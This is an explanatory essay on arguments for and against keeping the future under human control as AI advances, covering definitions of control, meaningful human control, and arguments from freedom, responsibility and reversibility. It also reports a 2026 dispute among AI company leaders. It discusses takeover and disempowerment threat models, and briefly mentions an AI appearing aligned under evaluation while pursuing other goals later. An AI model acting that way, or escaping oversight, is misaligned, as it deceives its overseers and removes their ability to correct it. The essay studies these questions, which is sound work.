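# Keeping the future under human control: the arguments and the evidence

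## What it means to control the future, and to lose control of it

People who want to keep the future under human control think that people should keep the power to steer where technology, and above all artificial intelligence (AI), takes them. Their position combines two claims, that people ought to keep control and that they can. An argument for one often doesn't support the other. Someone could think that control is well worth keeping but already too late to save, or that people could keep it quite easily but would do better to give it up. The two claims are still connected, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A proof that people cannot control a certain machine would therefore end any duty to control it, but the case for not building the machine would remain and probably become stronger.

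If people did not settle the outcome, a process, a force or an entity might. An arms race is one such process. Two states may each prefer a world in which neither has some new weapon, yet each builds it for fear that the other will, and both end up armed although neither government chose that outcome. Some people see technology as a force that follows its own course. In their view, someone will eventually build whatever can be built, and laws and protests change only the date. Most writing about AI is about the third case, an entity. This is usually a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. If the resulting AI had aims of its own and could defeat every attempt to stop it, those aims would determine what happened.

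How bad that would be depends partly on alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a precise definition by a writer named Worley. For an AI system A, a person H and a set of choices, let U_A and U_H be numbers that express how highly each of them values a choice. A is aligned with H if, for any two choices x and y in the set, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). This means that whenever the person values y at least as much as x, so does the machine. A machine could meet this condition and still be outside human control, taking orders from no one. People who lived under it would get what they wanted for as long as the match lasted, but would have no means of repairing it if it failed.

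### Setting goals and getting them

Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI discuss loss of control in their safety policies, as do many academics in their work, but few of them say what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. The definition excludes travelling faster than light, which nobody can attain, and winning the lottery, which a gambler may do but not reliably. It also excludes control of the sunrise, which will happen whatever anyone does.

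Chin and colleagues deliberately leave control *over* a person or a machine out of this definition, because they care about whether people get what they want. A farmer can have a good harvest and still go hungry if he cannot cook. On this definition, people can lose control to AI without any AI gaining it.

They also write the idea as a function, f(g, s), whose inputs are a goal g and a "system" s, meaning the tools, people and institutions someone uses to reach the goal. The function's value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it. Someone is in control of a goal g if they have a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. They are in control without qualification if f(g, s) = yes for every pair of goal and system they actually choose.

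Read strictly, the unqualified version counts a society as in control even if it has given up every goal its machines might obstruct. The definition cannot easily rule this out, because it leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. The goal-by-goal version is more useful because one can take a goal that people care about, such as a dependable food supply, and ask whether they still have any system that would secure it.

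Some writers deny that there was ever any control to lose, as Lee did about AI in 2021. Using social systems theory, Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that an outsider can disturb a political or social system but never command it. They recommend gentler methods, such as watching how the system runs and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that those methods are much of what they mean by control. The reply seems right. A shepherd with a good dog moves the flock without directing each sheep. If "control" meant perfect command, nobody would have it, and we couldn't use the word to distinguish a government that can usually do what it sets out to do from one that can't.

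### Four conditions, and a company that fails each of them

According to Chin and colleagues, control requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, enough variety of response, and aligned goals among the parts. Their recurring example, a delivery company with a fleet of trucks, can fail to meet all four requirements.

**Setting and resetting goals.** Staying in control can require giving up a small goal to save a larger one. When bad weather closes a road on a delivery company's planned route, the company can move the parcels some other way, deliver them late, or cancel a run that would cost more than it earns. If it keeps sending the truck towards the closed road, it achieves neither goal. A worse failure is being unable to set goals at all, as with a parliament in deadlock or a patient in a coma.

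A working control loop is a repeated cycle of noticing what happens, deciding what to do and intervening. A driver blinded by low sun fails at noticing, one who sees an obstacle but is too tired to steer around it fails at deciding, and one whose brakes give out fails at intervening. Good decisions also need a good model of the surroundings, a requirement the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby stated as a theorem in 1970. A company that plans its routes using last year's traffic can go wrong even with careful managers and sound trucks.

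**Enough variety of response.** Ashby's law of requisite variety says that a system must have enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets. The delivery company can replace one crashed truck, but if an earthquake keeps most of its drivers off the road, it has no response that would get the parcels delivered. Responses must also be fast enough as well as strong enough. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. And a system may have responses that it never uses. If an owner caps a heater to save fuel, its unused power doesn't help in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its intrinsic variety and what it will do its effective variety.

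**Aligned goals among the parts.** The company pays a bonus for completed deliveries and counts a delivery whenever a driver scans a parcel at the right address. A driver scans the parcels and keeps them. He has set a goal and achieved it, so he is in control and the company is not. Alignment in this sense does not require everyone to want the same things. The company has no reason to care that the driver is learning the guitar, because that goal does not affect its own.

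Greater variety in what an agent can do makes it harder to keep the agent aligned. A company that lets drivers improvise will cope better with closed roads, but it will also give a dishonest driver more room to misbehave. Strict rules have the opposite effects. Anyone who hands work to a capable AI system faces the same trade-off, since a system that can deal with more situations also has more ways of going against its user.

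AI can also break the variety condition from outside, by making the surroundings harder to handle. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts, where AI has made false evidence easy to produce while checking it remains hard. A court that could no longer keep up would have lost some control of its purpose, even though no machine had replaced its judges and the AI involved was far from superintelligent. A related worry, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, is that humans could lose influence through many small delegations, without any seizure of power.

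### Uncontrolled and uncontrollable

An outcome is *uncontrolled* if nobody steers it, though people could. It is *uncontrollable* if nothing people could do would reliably change it. The two can look alike to an ordinary citizen, but someone should take control of an uncontrolled process, whereas people can only prepare for an uncontrollable one or try to avoid it.

Whether the arms race can be controlled depends on whose actions one counts. Neither state can end the race alone, so for each it is close to uncontrollable. Both together perhaps could, if each could check that the other was keeping its word, so for the pair it may be merely uncontrolled. The belief that technology follows its own course is a very broad claim of uncontrollability. It covers every technology and everyone who might act, so a single technology that people did stop would count against it. People who accept the belief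 will not try to control technology, which can make the belief look true.

Whether a superintelligence is under human control may change over time. Yampolskiy argues that people could never fully control one. If he is right, somebody would still have controlled the decision to build it until the day they switched it on. The claim that we can't control a superintelligence therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that we can't stop anyone from building one.

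A system can also be uncontrollable for reasons other than great intelligence. Chin and colleagues mention an automated system that runs somewhere out of reach, or on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain, with no central off switch). Its owners may be unable to shut it down, however simple it is. They also describe an owner who paid so much for an AI system that he will not replace it when his goals change. He has lost some control too, but only because he finds replacing it too expensive. By contrast, Yampolskiy grants that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, because they can check every line of it.

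### Whose control, and at what level

Control always belongs to someone, and different people can hold it at different levels. The operator of a self-driving taxi, whether a passenger or a safety driver, may be able to stop it. The company that runs the fleet decides where the taxis go and what software they use. The state writes the traffic rules and can revoke the company's permit. Humanity as a whole, to the extent that it makes decisions collectively, decides what kinds of machines will be on the roads.

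Losing control at one level does not always mean losing it at the next. If a driver skids off the road, the delivery company can send another truck. On the *Titanic*, the captain lost his ship and his life, but the passengers who found a place in a lifeboat still reached America, late and without their luggage. A gain at one level does not always help the others either. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may strengthen its own control by weakening theirs. Everybody can also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the large language models that businesses used through programming interfaces, so a fault at one supplier could disable many companies on the same day.

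This makes the phrase "human control" looser than it sounds. If one ruler commanded an obedient superintelligence, humans would in a sense be in control, but nearly everyone alive would have lost it. Yampolskiy argues that in the opposite case, where any random user can command the machine, you do not control it either. It is also not obvious that humanity as a whole can hold control, since it has no forum for setting its goals. Chin and colleagues do allow loose communities to count. Mathematicians across the world, for example, pursue new mathematics with nobody in charge of the field. But mathematicians largely agree on their goals, and it is much harder to say that of eight billion people. Defenders of human control therefore need to say which humans they mean.

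### Meaningful human control

Arguments about autonomous weapons produced another idea of control, centred on responsibility. Critics feared that weapons which choose and attack targets by themselves would open a responsibility gap, where nobody could fairly be blamed for a harm because nobody could have foreseen or prevented the machine's act. Campaigners and diplomats answered that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase caught on before anyone had worked out a theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

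Control is called "meaningful" because a person at the controls may control very little. An operator whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but decides nothing. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes controllers who can no longer steer because the machine decides so fast and draws on so much information, yet who remain in the loop or legally liable. Conversely, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* treats meaningful human control as a way for people to exert control when they are not operating the machine.

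Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an act if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. If a machine counts as part of the mechanism through which people act, each of these two requirements becomes a condition on the machine and the people around it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. The system meets the condition if it would have behaved differently to match different facts or different human reasons. Good results alone do not show that a system meets the condition. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without fail, but it did so by detecting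 the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who can understand both what the system is capable of and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who is in no state to control anything when he crashes but is responsible because he decided to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, then nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

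A system can pass both tests and still do terrible things. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot respect the laws of war has it under meaningful control, and is guilty for that reason. The theory also leaves open which reasons count and whose, which may include those of designers or lawmakers as well as the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about ethics may therefore disagree about whether a given machine is under control. Engineers have found the conditions hard to apply, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system would need to meet them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still vague and contested in law.

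Control in the sense of setting and getting goals can exist without meaningful human control. A bank might earn steady profits from a lending program that nobody at the bank, or at the firm that wrote it, can understand. The bank would control its profits in that sense, but it would completely fail the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

### A car told to stop

Yampolskiy describes what a self-driving car would do, under each of four grades of control, when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

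Under *explicit* control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of the highway. She keeps the whole decision, including the parts she did not think about. That is what she wants if she has smelled smoke, but if she has only dropped her phone, a truck may hit her from behind. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this problem using terms from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. A machine can perfectly track a person's proximal reasons, which are narrow and close in time, such as the intention to brake now, and still fail her distal reasons, which lie further off, such as wanting to get home alive.

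Under *implicit* control the car still obeys, but at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. This protects the passenger from her own careless timing, but she no longer chooses the moment. The company that programmed the car or the authority that licensed it decides what counts as safe, so the control she gives up passes to the company and the state. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not call this a loss of meaningful control, because a car should follow the traffic rules that society has set and may ignore one driver's own interpretation of them.

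Under *aligned* control, the car infers that she is probably looking for a restroom and drives on to the next rest stop. She no longer has to spell out what she means, but the car now treats her words as evidence of her wishes rather than as an instruction, and it can misread them. She may, for example, have wanted to stop because she saw someone lying hurt at the roadside. She can still correct the car if she notices the mistake in time and the car does not treat "No, stop *here*" as more evidence to interpret.

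Under *delegated* control, the car doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it believes a workout would do her good. She may end up healthier, and she is spared the trouble of deciding. But she no longer sets the goals, and Yampolskiy says plainly that the AI is in control at this grade. How much she has lost depends on whether the car will drive on if she tells it to, which the example leaves open. If it will, the car makes the choices but she can still overrule it. Without that veto, and if people had agreed to the arrangement for good, it would be a handover, meaning a deliberate and lasting transfer of decision authority from people to AI systems.

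Yampolskiy concludes that people can only trade safety against control and can never be guaranteed both. This looks too pessimistic for a car. A passenger with the implicit setting and an emergency brake has most of the safety and control anyone could want, even though neither is guaranteed. Keeping control sacrifices much more safety when the machine understands the situation far better than people do, because any order they insist on is then likely to be worse than what the machine would have done.

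The theory of meaningful human control does not clearly forbid the car that drives its passenger to the gym. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a stricter reading of the tracking condition, under which a machine must respond to the reasons that really bear on what a person should do, not only to the considerations that happen to move her. Exercise may well be good for the passenger, so the gym car might pass under this reading, while the car that stops dead on the highway because she told it to would fail. To rule out the gym car, one has to count the fact that the decision is hers among the reasons the machine must respect.

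## Moral arguments for keeping decisions in human hands

Anyone who objects to the gym car because the decision was the passenger's has to explain why that matters when the machine decides well. Philosophers have offered explanations based on freedom, responsibility, and the danger of irreversible mistakes.

### Self-determination

1. People are unfree to the extent that another agent could interfere in their choices as it pleased, whether or not it ever does.
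2. A superintelligence that nobody could overrule would be able to interfere in anyone's choices as it pleased, however kind it was.
3. People should not make themselves unfree.
4. So people should not create such a superintelligence or hand their decisions over to it.

The first premise comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that began in ancient Rome and defines freedom as *non-domination*, the absence of anyone with the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. Pettit, its best-known living defender, argues for this definition in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* by starting from two rival views. Thomas Hobbes thought that a person is unfree only when something blocks the option he wants. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, so he required every option to be open, including those the person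 doesn't want. Pettit agrees but adds that a person is still unfree if someone else can close any of those options at will. Even if that power is never used, the person chooses only with the other's permission. Roman writers took the same view of a slave with a kindly master. Modern examples are a wife whose husband has legal powers over her that he never uses, and an employee whose boss can fire her at will.

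Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. The degree depends on whether the stronger party's power lasts or comes from a moment's luck, as a mugger's does, and on how much trouble or danger that party would face in using it. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would have lasting power and could use it with little trouble or danger.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this account to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we are lucky, the computers might keep us as pets. Many researchers have responded by trying to work out how to make a superintelligence care about people. Sparrow thinks this misses what is wrong with being a pet, because even a kind owner still has power over the pet. Governments have great power too, but citizens can challenge their decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow them, whereas nobody could overthrow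 a superintelligence. Its greater knowledge would not give it a right to rule either, just as a doctor who may know exactly what you should eat is not entitled to control your meals. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy".

The second premise is harder to defend for an AI that is certain never to turn on people because it will never want to. Sparrow thinks people would still be unfree, since the machine could harm them *if* it wanted to. This seems to stretch the idea of unfreedom too far. People have to humour a doorkeeper only if he might change his mind. Sparrow partly concedes this, allowing that people would remain free if the machine's design made hostile wishes impossible, but he doubts that anyone could build such a machine or that it would still count as an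 agent. Luck (2024) responds to the doubt about agency in *Freedom, AI and God*, arguing that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents. That leaves the doubt about whether anyone could build such a machine. Sparrow adds that if designers fixed the machine's motives permanently, its view of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

Luck's main target is the third premise. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. In one version, people have a friendly AI that cannot act against human interests, and they carry out the plan. In the other, the AI can do so and stops them. People live under domination in the second version, yet it is plainly the better future. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, provided something could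 still stop them for the right reasons. Parents have that kind of power over children, and few people would abolish it. He also points out that anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should hope that God does not exist.

The story shows that other things, such as the aliens' lives, can outweigh freedom. It does not show that adults should accept a master for their own good, and Luck says he does not mean the comparison with children to show that. Societies also stop most atrocities without a master, using police and courts that citizens can challenge. An AI is necessary in the story only because all of humanity is wrong at once. So the third premise should be that people need a very strong reason before they make themselves unfree. With that premise, the argument weighs heavily against handover but does not rule it out.

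### What people could lose

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes three things AI systems might do to people if they seized power. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over her players but does not dominate them, because they consent to it and she uses it to help them. *Incapacitation* takes away people's capacity to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. *Disenfranchisement* takes away humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

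These kinds of loss can occur separately. Minsky's pets might enjoy pleasant lives although they had no say in anything. An AI that grew rich and hired people could direct their work without making their lives outside work worse. Bales mostly sets aside whether any of this would be bad, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different matter from the loss of democratic control. His categories therefore don't supply a moral premise, but they help show how much one has to assume about AI before each kind of loss becomes likely.

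Domination in Pettit's sense requires the fewest assumptions, because having power over people is enough, even if it is never used. Bales thinks it would plausibly follow if AI systems ran armies and economies and did not care about people, unless other AI systems that did care restrained them. The other two losses depend on the systems' goals. An AI meant to make as much money as possible, by any means and for ever, might have reason to take over civilisation, while one whose goal is to advise on a single share purchase in the next minute has none. An AI also has reason to rule people only if it is strong enough to do so but still weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance. Even then, trade might take fewer resources than force.

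The argument from non-domination is much stronger against control by an entity than against control by a process such as an arms race. Pettit holds that only another agent's control makes a choice unfree, and an arms race is not an agent. He finds it implausible that people should object to every impersonal influence they have not brought under their control, such as unplanned changes in their language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a broader definition, under which "systems" can dominate as well as agents, but Pettit counts social structures only because they help some agents to dominate others. "Disenfranchisement" better describes how an arms race affects people, because it depends on how little influence they have, not on whether another will has replaced theirs. The objection to losing control must then rest on the value of having a say, which needs its own defence.

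The argument could also count against human control of AI. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who points out that controlling oneself is usually good, whereas controlling others, as slaveholders did, is not. If an AI ever had a claim to freedom, the argument against kind masters would apply to its owners.

### Responsibility

1. When a decision leads to a grave wrong, somebody ought to answer for it.
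2. Nobody can fairly answer for an act that they could neither foresee nor prevent.
3. When a machine learns for itself how to act, there will be some acts that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.
4. So people should not leave decisions that can lead to grave wrongs to such machines.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the technical case for the third premise. He starts from how people normally divide responsibility between the maker and the user of a device. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Both judgments rely on a shared understanding of what candles do. With a learning machine there may be no such understanding. Matthias describes an office lift that adapts to traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting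 costs a great deal of money. The programmer may have done everything right, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Nobody could have found this error by inspecting the lift at the factory, since the lift changed its own settings after it went into service.

Examining the inside of a neural network may not help much. The network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, which Matthias says nobody can read as rules. Researchers have made progress since 2004, but Rost says their methods identify individual features inside large models and do not explain decisions.

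Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, and he calls instead for changes in moral practice and the law. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should answer when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally count as a war crime, such as bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers built the weapon to make its own decisions, the commander did not pick the target, and punishing a machine makes little sense. Sparrow argues that if nobody can answer for such killings, armies should not use the weapon.

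The third premise is weaker than it looks. Nobody foresaw that this lift would strand this executive, but its makers knew that their lifts would sometimes strand people. Matthias himself allows that they might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Similarly, a commander who knowingly launches an unreliable weapon is to blame for taking that risk, and one who launches a weapon with no idea what it will do is even more reckless. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

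Lawyers have a different reply, since the law often assigns liability without fault. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for a mauling even if the cage was sound. Employers pay for harm their staff do at work, and manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. Legislators could extend these rules to learning machines, so that the executive's firm could recover its money without proving that anyone had been careless. Matthias mentions product liability, as well as insurance and taxation, which spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

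Liability without fault settles who pays but not who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. Roughly, in a culpability gap, nobody deserves the blame; in a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain what they did; in a public accountability gap, officials cannot justify their decisions to citizens; and in an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use a system feel no duty to prevent harm. Liability without fault probably encourages active responsibility, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It does less for accountability and nothing for culpability, so compensation alone may not satisfy the family of a soldier killed while surrendering.

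Liability also depends on human control at a higher level, because someone has to run a court that can enforce its judgments. The defendant needs enough money to compensate for the harm, which the lift company probably has. If a system that nobody could overrule took power, no court could enforce a judgment against it, and damages from its makers would hardly compensate people who could no longer govern themselves.

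A responsibility gap can be worth accepting even where it is real. Suppose careless surgeons killed 100 patients a year and machines would kill 10, but nobody would be to blame for those 10 deaths. Most patients would choose the machines. The responsibility argument is more persuasive about punishment, war and government, where people expect someone to justify the decision to them as well as get it right.

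### Reversibility

1. People who hand decisions to a machine may be wrong about the machine, or about what they should want from it.
2. If they can take the decisions back, they can limit the damage. If they can't, the damage may last for ever.
3. Nobody could take decisions back from a machine that nobody can overrule.
4. So people should keep the arrangement revocable, at least until the chance of a mistake is very small.

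The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a very strict version of this argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He accepted that every action is a gamble, and that people often risk what belongs to others as well as what is their own. But he held that nobody may risk the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. With so much at risk, he thought, people should give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. He did allow leaders to take extreme risks to prevent a terrible evil, but not to improve a life that is already tolerable.

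Jonas's rule is hard to apply when every option carries some risk of extinction. If a machine could prevent a nuclear war, refusing to give it control might also put humanity's existence at risk. The rule gives clearer guidance when people want to hand over control for wealth or comfort and could safely refuse.

Toby Ord's version, in *The Precipice* (2020), is less absolute. He proposes that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then spend as long as it needs on a "long reflection" about what kind of future would be best, before it takes any irreversible step. Many people in 1700 saw nothing wrong with slavery, and if they had been able to make their values permanent, they would have made that mistake permanent too. A perfectly aligned machine would not remove this danger, since it would pursue what people want now. Under Ord's proposal, humanity might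 still choose to hand over control at the end of its reflection. But everyone would have to hold back until then, and any authority strong enough to enforce this would itself need oversight.

### Putting numbers on a handover

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a system is good with probability p. An irrevocable handover is worth 100 if the system is good and −500 if it is bad. A revocable arrangement is worth only 70 if the system is good, because supervision slows it down, but −20 if it is bad, because people stop it early. The expected values are:

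- irrevocable handover: 100p − 500(1 − p) = 600p − 500
- revocable arrangement: 70p − 20(1 − p) = 90p − 20

At p = 0.9 the handover is worth 40 and the revocable arrangement 61, so a 90% chance that the system is good is not enough to justify the handover. The two are equal when 510p = 480, which makes p about 0.94. Compared with the revocable arrangement, the handover gains an extra 30 if the system is good and loses an extra 480 if it is bad, so it is the better choice only if the odds that the system is good are above 480 to 30, or 16 to 1.

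Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Handover at p = 0.9 | Revocable at p = 0.9 | Handover wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 61 | 0.94 |
| A bad handover is worth −100 | 80 | 61 | 0.73 |
| A bad handover is worth −5,000 | −410 | 61 | 0.994 |
| Supervision costs little, so a good revocable system is worth 95 | 40 | 83.5 | 0.99 |
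| Delay costs 30, so a good revocable system is worth 40 | 40 | 34 | 0.89 |
| Attempts to stop a bad system fail half the time | 40 | 37 | 0.89 |

Two people can agree on how likely the system is to be good and still disagree about handing decisions over to it, because one thinks a bad handover would mean a dull future and the other thinks it would mean extinction. Jonas's rule is the extreme case, in which the loss is unlimited and only certainty that the system is good would justify the handover.

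The probability p has to account for mistakes about values as well as mistakes about the machine. Suppose people are 95% sure that the system will do what they want and, independently, 90% sure that they want the right things. Then p is about 0.86, so the handover is worth 13 and the revocable arrangement is worth 57.

If the system is good, delay may mean that people die of diseases it would have cured. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, warns that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand over to an aligned AI, given how selfish and incompetent people are. At p = 0.9, the revocable arrangement loses its lead once the loss from delay exceeds about 23. It can also lose its lead through human incompetence. If keeping people in charge carried a 4% chance of a disaster worth −500 that a handover would avoid, the revocable arrangement would be worth about 39, just below the handover.

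But people who keep the power to revoke can still hand over later. Suppose they try the system out first, and the trial always reveals a bad system. The delay loses 10 if the system is good, so the plan is worth 90 if the system is good and −20 if it is bad. Its expected value at p = 0.9 is 79, which is higher than that of either handing over at once or never handing over. If half of all bad systems pass the trial, however, the plan is worth only 55, which is still better than handing over at once but worse than never handing over. Bad systems might pass such a trial. Rost notes that AI safety researchers have described how a system could appear aligned while people evaluate it and pursue other goals afterwards.

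The power to revoke also has to work. At p = 0.9, the revocable arrangement falls behind once attempts to stop a bad system fail more than about 44% of the time. Rost argues that the authority to override a governing AI must belong to identifiable human institutions, and that using it must not require abilities they lack. Checks such as demanding explanations and limiting a body's remit work separately on an institution like a central bank, but he finds that they would begin to fail together against a superintelligence, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it. A legal right to switch off the AI may therefore be worth very little, and the case for a revocable arrangement depends on how reliably people could actually do so.

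### If an AI proved wise and benevolent

In the reversibility argument, control matters almost entirely for its results. If people knew that an AI was benevolent, and wise enough to correct their mistaken values, p would be 1 and the handover would be worth 100 against 70, so keeping control would be a waste. Ord's case for waiting would no longer apply once the reflection was complete. Jonas might still object, because he thought that humanity's essence includes the capacity to bear responsibility, which people could lose under a perfectly kind ruler.

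If an AI were wise and benevolent, the responsibility argument would lose most of its force, because the AI would commit few wrongs for anyone to answer for and might explain its decisions better than officials do. One reason would remain, which is that answering for one's own decisions is part of being an adult. People who accept this value control at least partly for its own sake, although it seems to apply more to choosing a career than to timing traffic lights.

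The argument from self-determination applies even to a benevolent AI, because Pettit objects to kind masters as well as cruel ones. It is also the argument that most clearly rests on a value other than good results, though strictly that value is freedom from another's control, which is different from being in charge. The argument would no longer apply if the AI were incapable of turning on people, or if people could still overrule it. Incapacitation would presumably not happen under a benevolent AI, but disenfranchisement might. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether people value having a say in the future even when their say makes it no better.

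People might also struggle to check the proof. Rost discusses Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On that view, people need not understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record for themselves. They could count the patients an AI had cured, but they would find it much harder to judge a century-long economic plan based on reasoning no human could follow. They might then have to trust the AI's own claim to be benevolent.

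## Moral arguments for giving up control, and the replies

The simplest argument against human control is that it causes avoidable deaths. Suppose a hospital's AI system diagnoses illness better than its doctors do, but the doctors can overrule it. Some patients will die because a doctor overruled a correct diagnosis, and none of them agreed to die so that a human could make the final decision.

This can happen even with careful doctors. Suppose the system makes 10,000 diagnoses and gets 100 wrong. The doctors catch half of those mistakes, but they also overrule 2% of the correct diagnoses. They remove 50 errors and add 198, so the hospital ends up with 248 errors instead of 100. In general, let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that people correct, and f the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overrule. A human veto reduces the number of errors only if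 ec > (1 − e)f. With the doctors' figures, the machine would have to be wrong more than about 3.8% of the time for their veto to reduce errors.

The veto may still be worth keeping if some errors are much worse than others. Here it reduces total harm if the mistakes the doctors catch would have done, on average, at least about four times as much harm as the ones they add. That could be true of a system that is nearly always right but occasionally makes a catastrophic mistake.

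Still, the argument is good where people can measure the machine's record. It also doesn't threaten human control, if control means setting goals and reliably achieving them. A patient who wants to get well and chooses the machine because it is more likely to cure her gains control over her health.

Government is different because much of the disagreement is about what counts as a better decision. A machine might predict exactly how many people would die on a city's roads at each speed limit, but its record of good predictions would not settle how much travel time the city should give up to save one life.

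### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 AI companies quarrelled publicly over the argument from better decisions. *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, cited unnamed sources on the views held inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They said it was commonly believed there that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. According to Mills, proponents argue that if AI had a proven record of curing illness and averting disasters that no human could match, people would be irrational, and perhaps immoral, to insist on staying in control. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that if the cars prove safer than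 human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He also said that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

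Amodei replied the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. For thousands of years, he wrote, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

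He accused his critics of confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called his view of automation mixed. He thought it could save many lives, but he saw reasons to limit it where AI builds its own successors, where people lose their jobs too quickly to adapt, and where people cannot trust an AI's work on alignment. He added that people may simply want to keep doing some things themselves, even if AI does them better.

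Under this distinction, AI could still save many of the lives that better decisions would save, since it can design a drug without governing. But it is less clear where a task ends and governing begins. An AI that decides which patients get a scarce drug is carrying out a task for the hospital, but it is also ruling on who lives. If AIs took on many such tasks, they could end up governing without anyone having decided to hand over control.

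Amodei also accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they repeat slogans about human agency while their products automate as much as everyone else's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was one of several executives who had recently spoken in those terms. He had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek, 2026). He had also said that asking people to lose all agency in exchange for a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). It may be a terrible pitch, but a cancer patient could still think the trade worthwhile. The better reply is that curing cancer does not require people to give up their agency.

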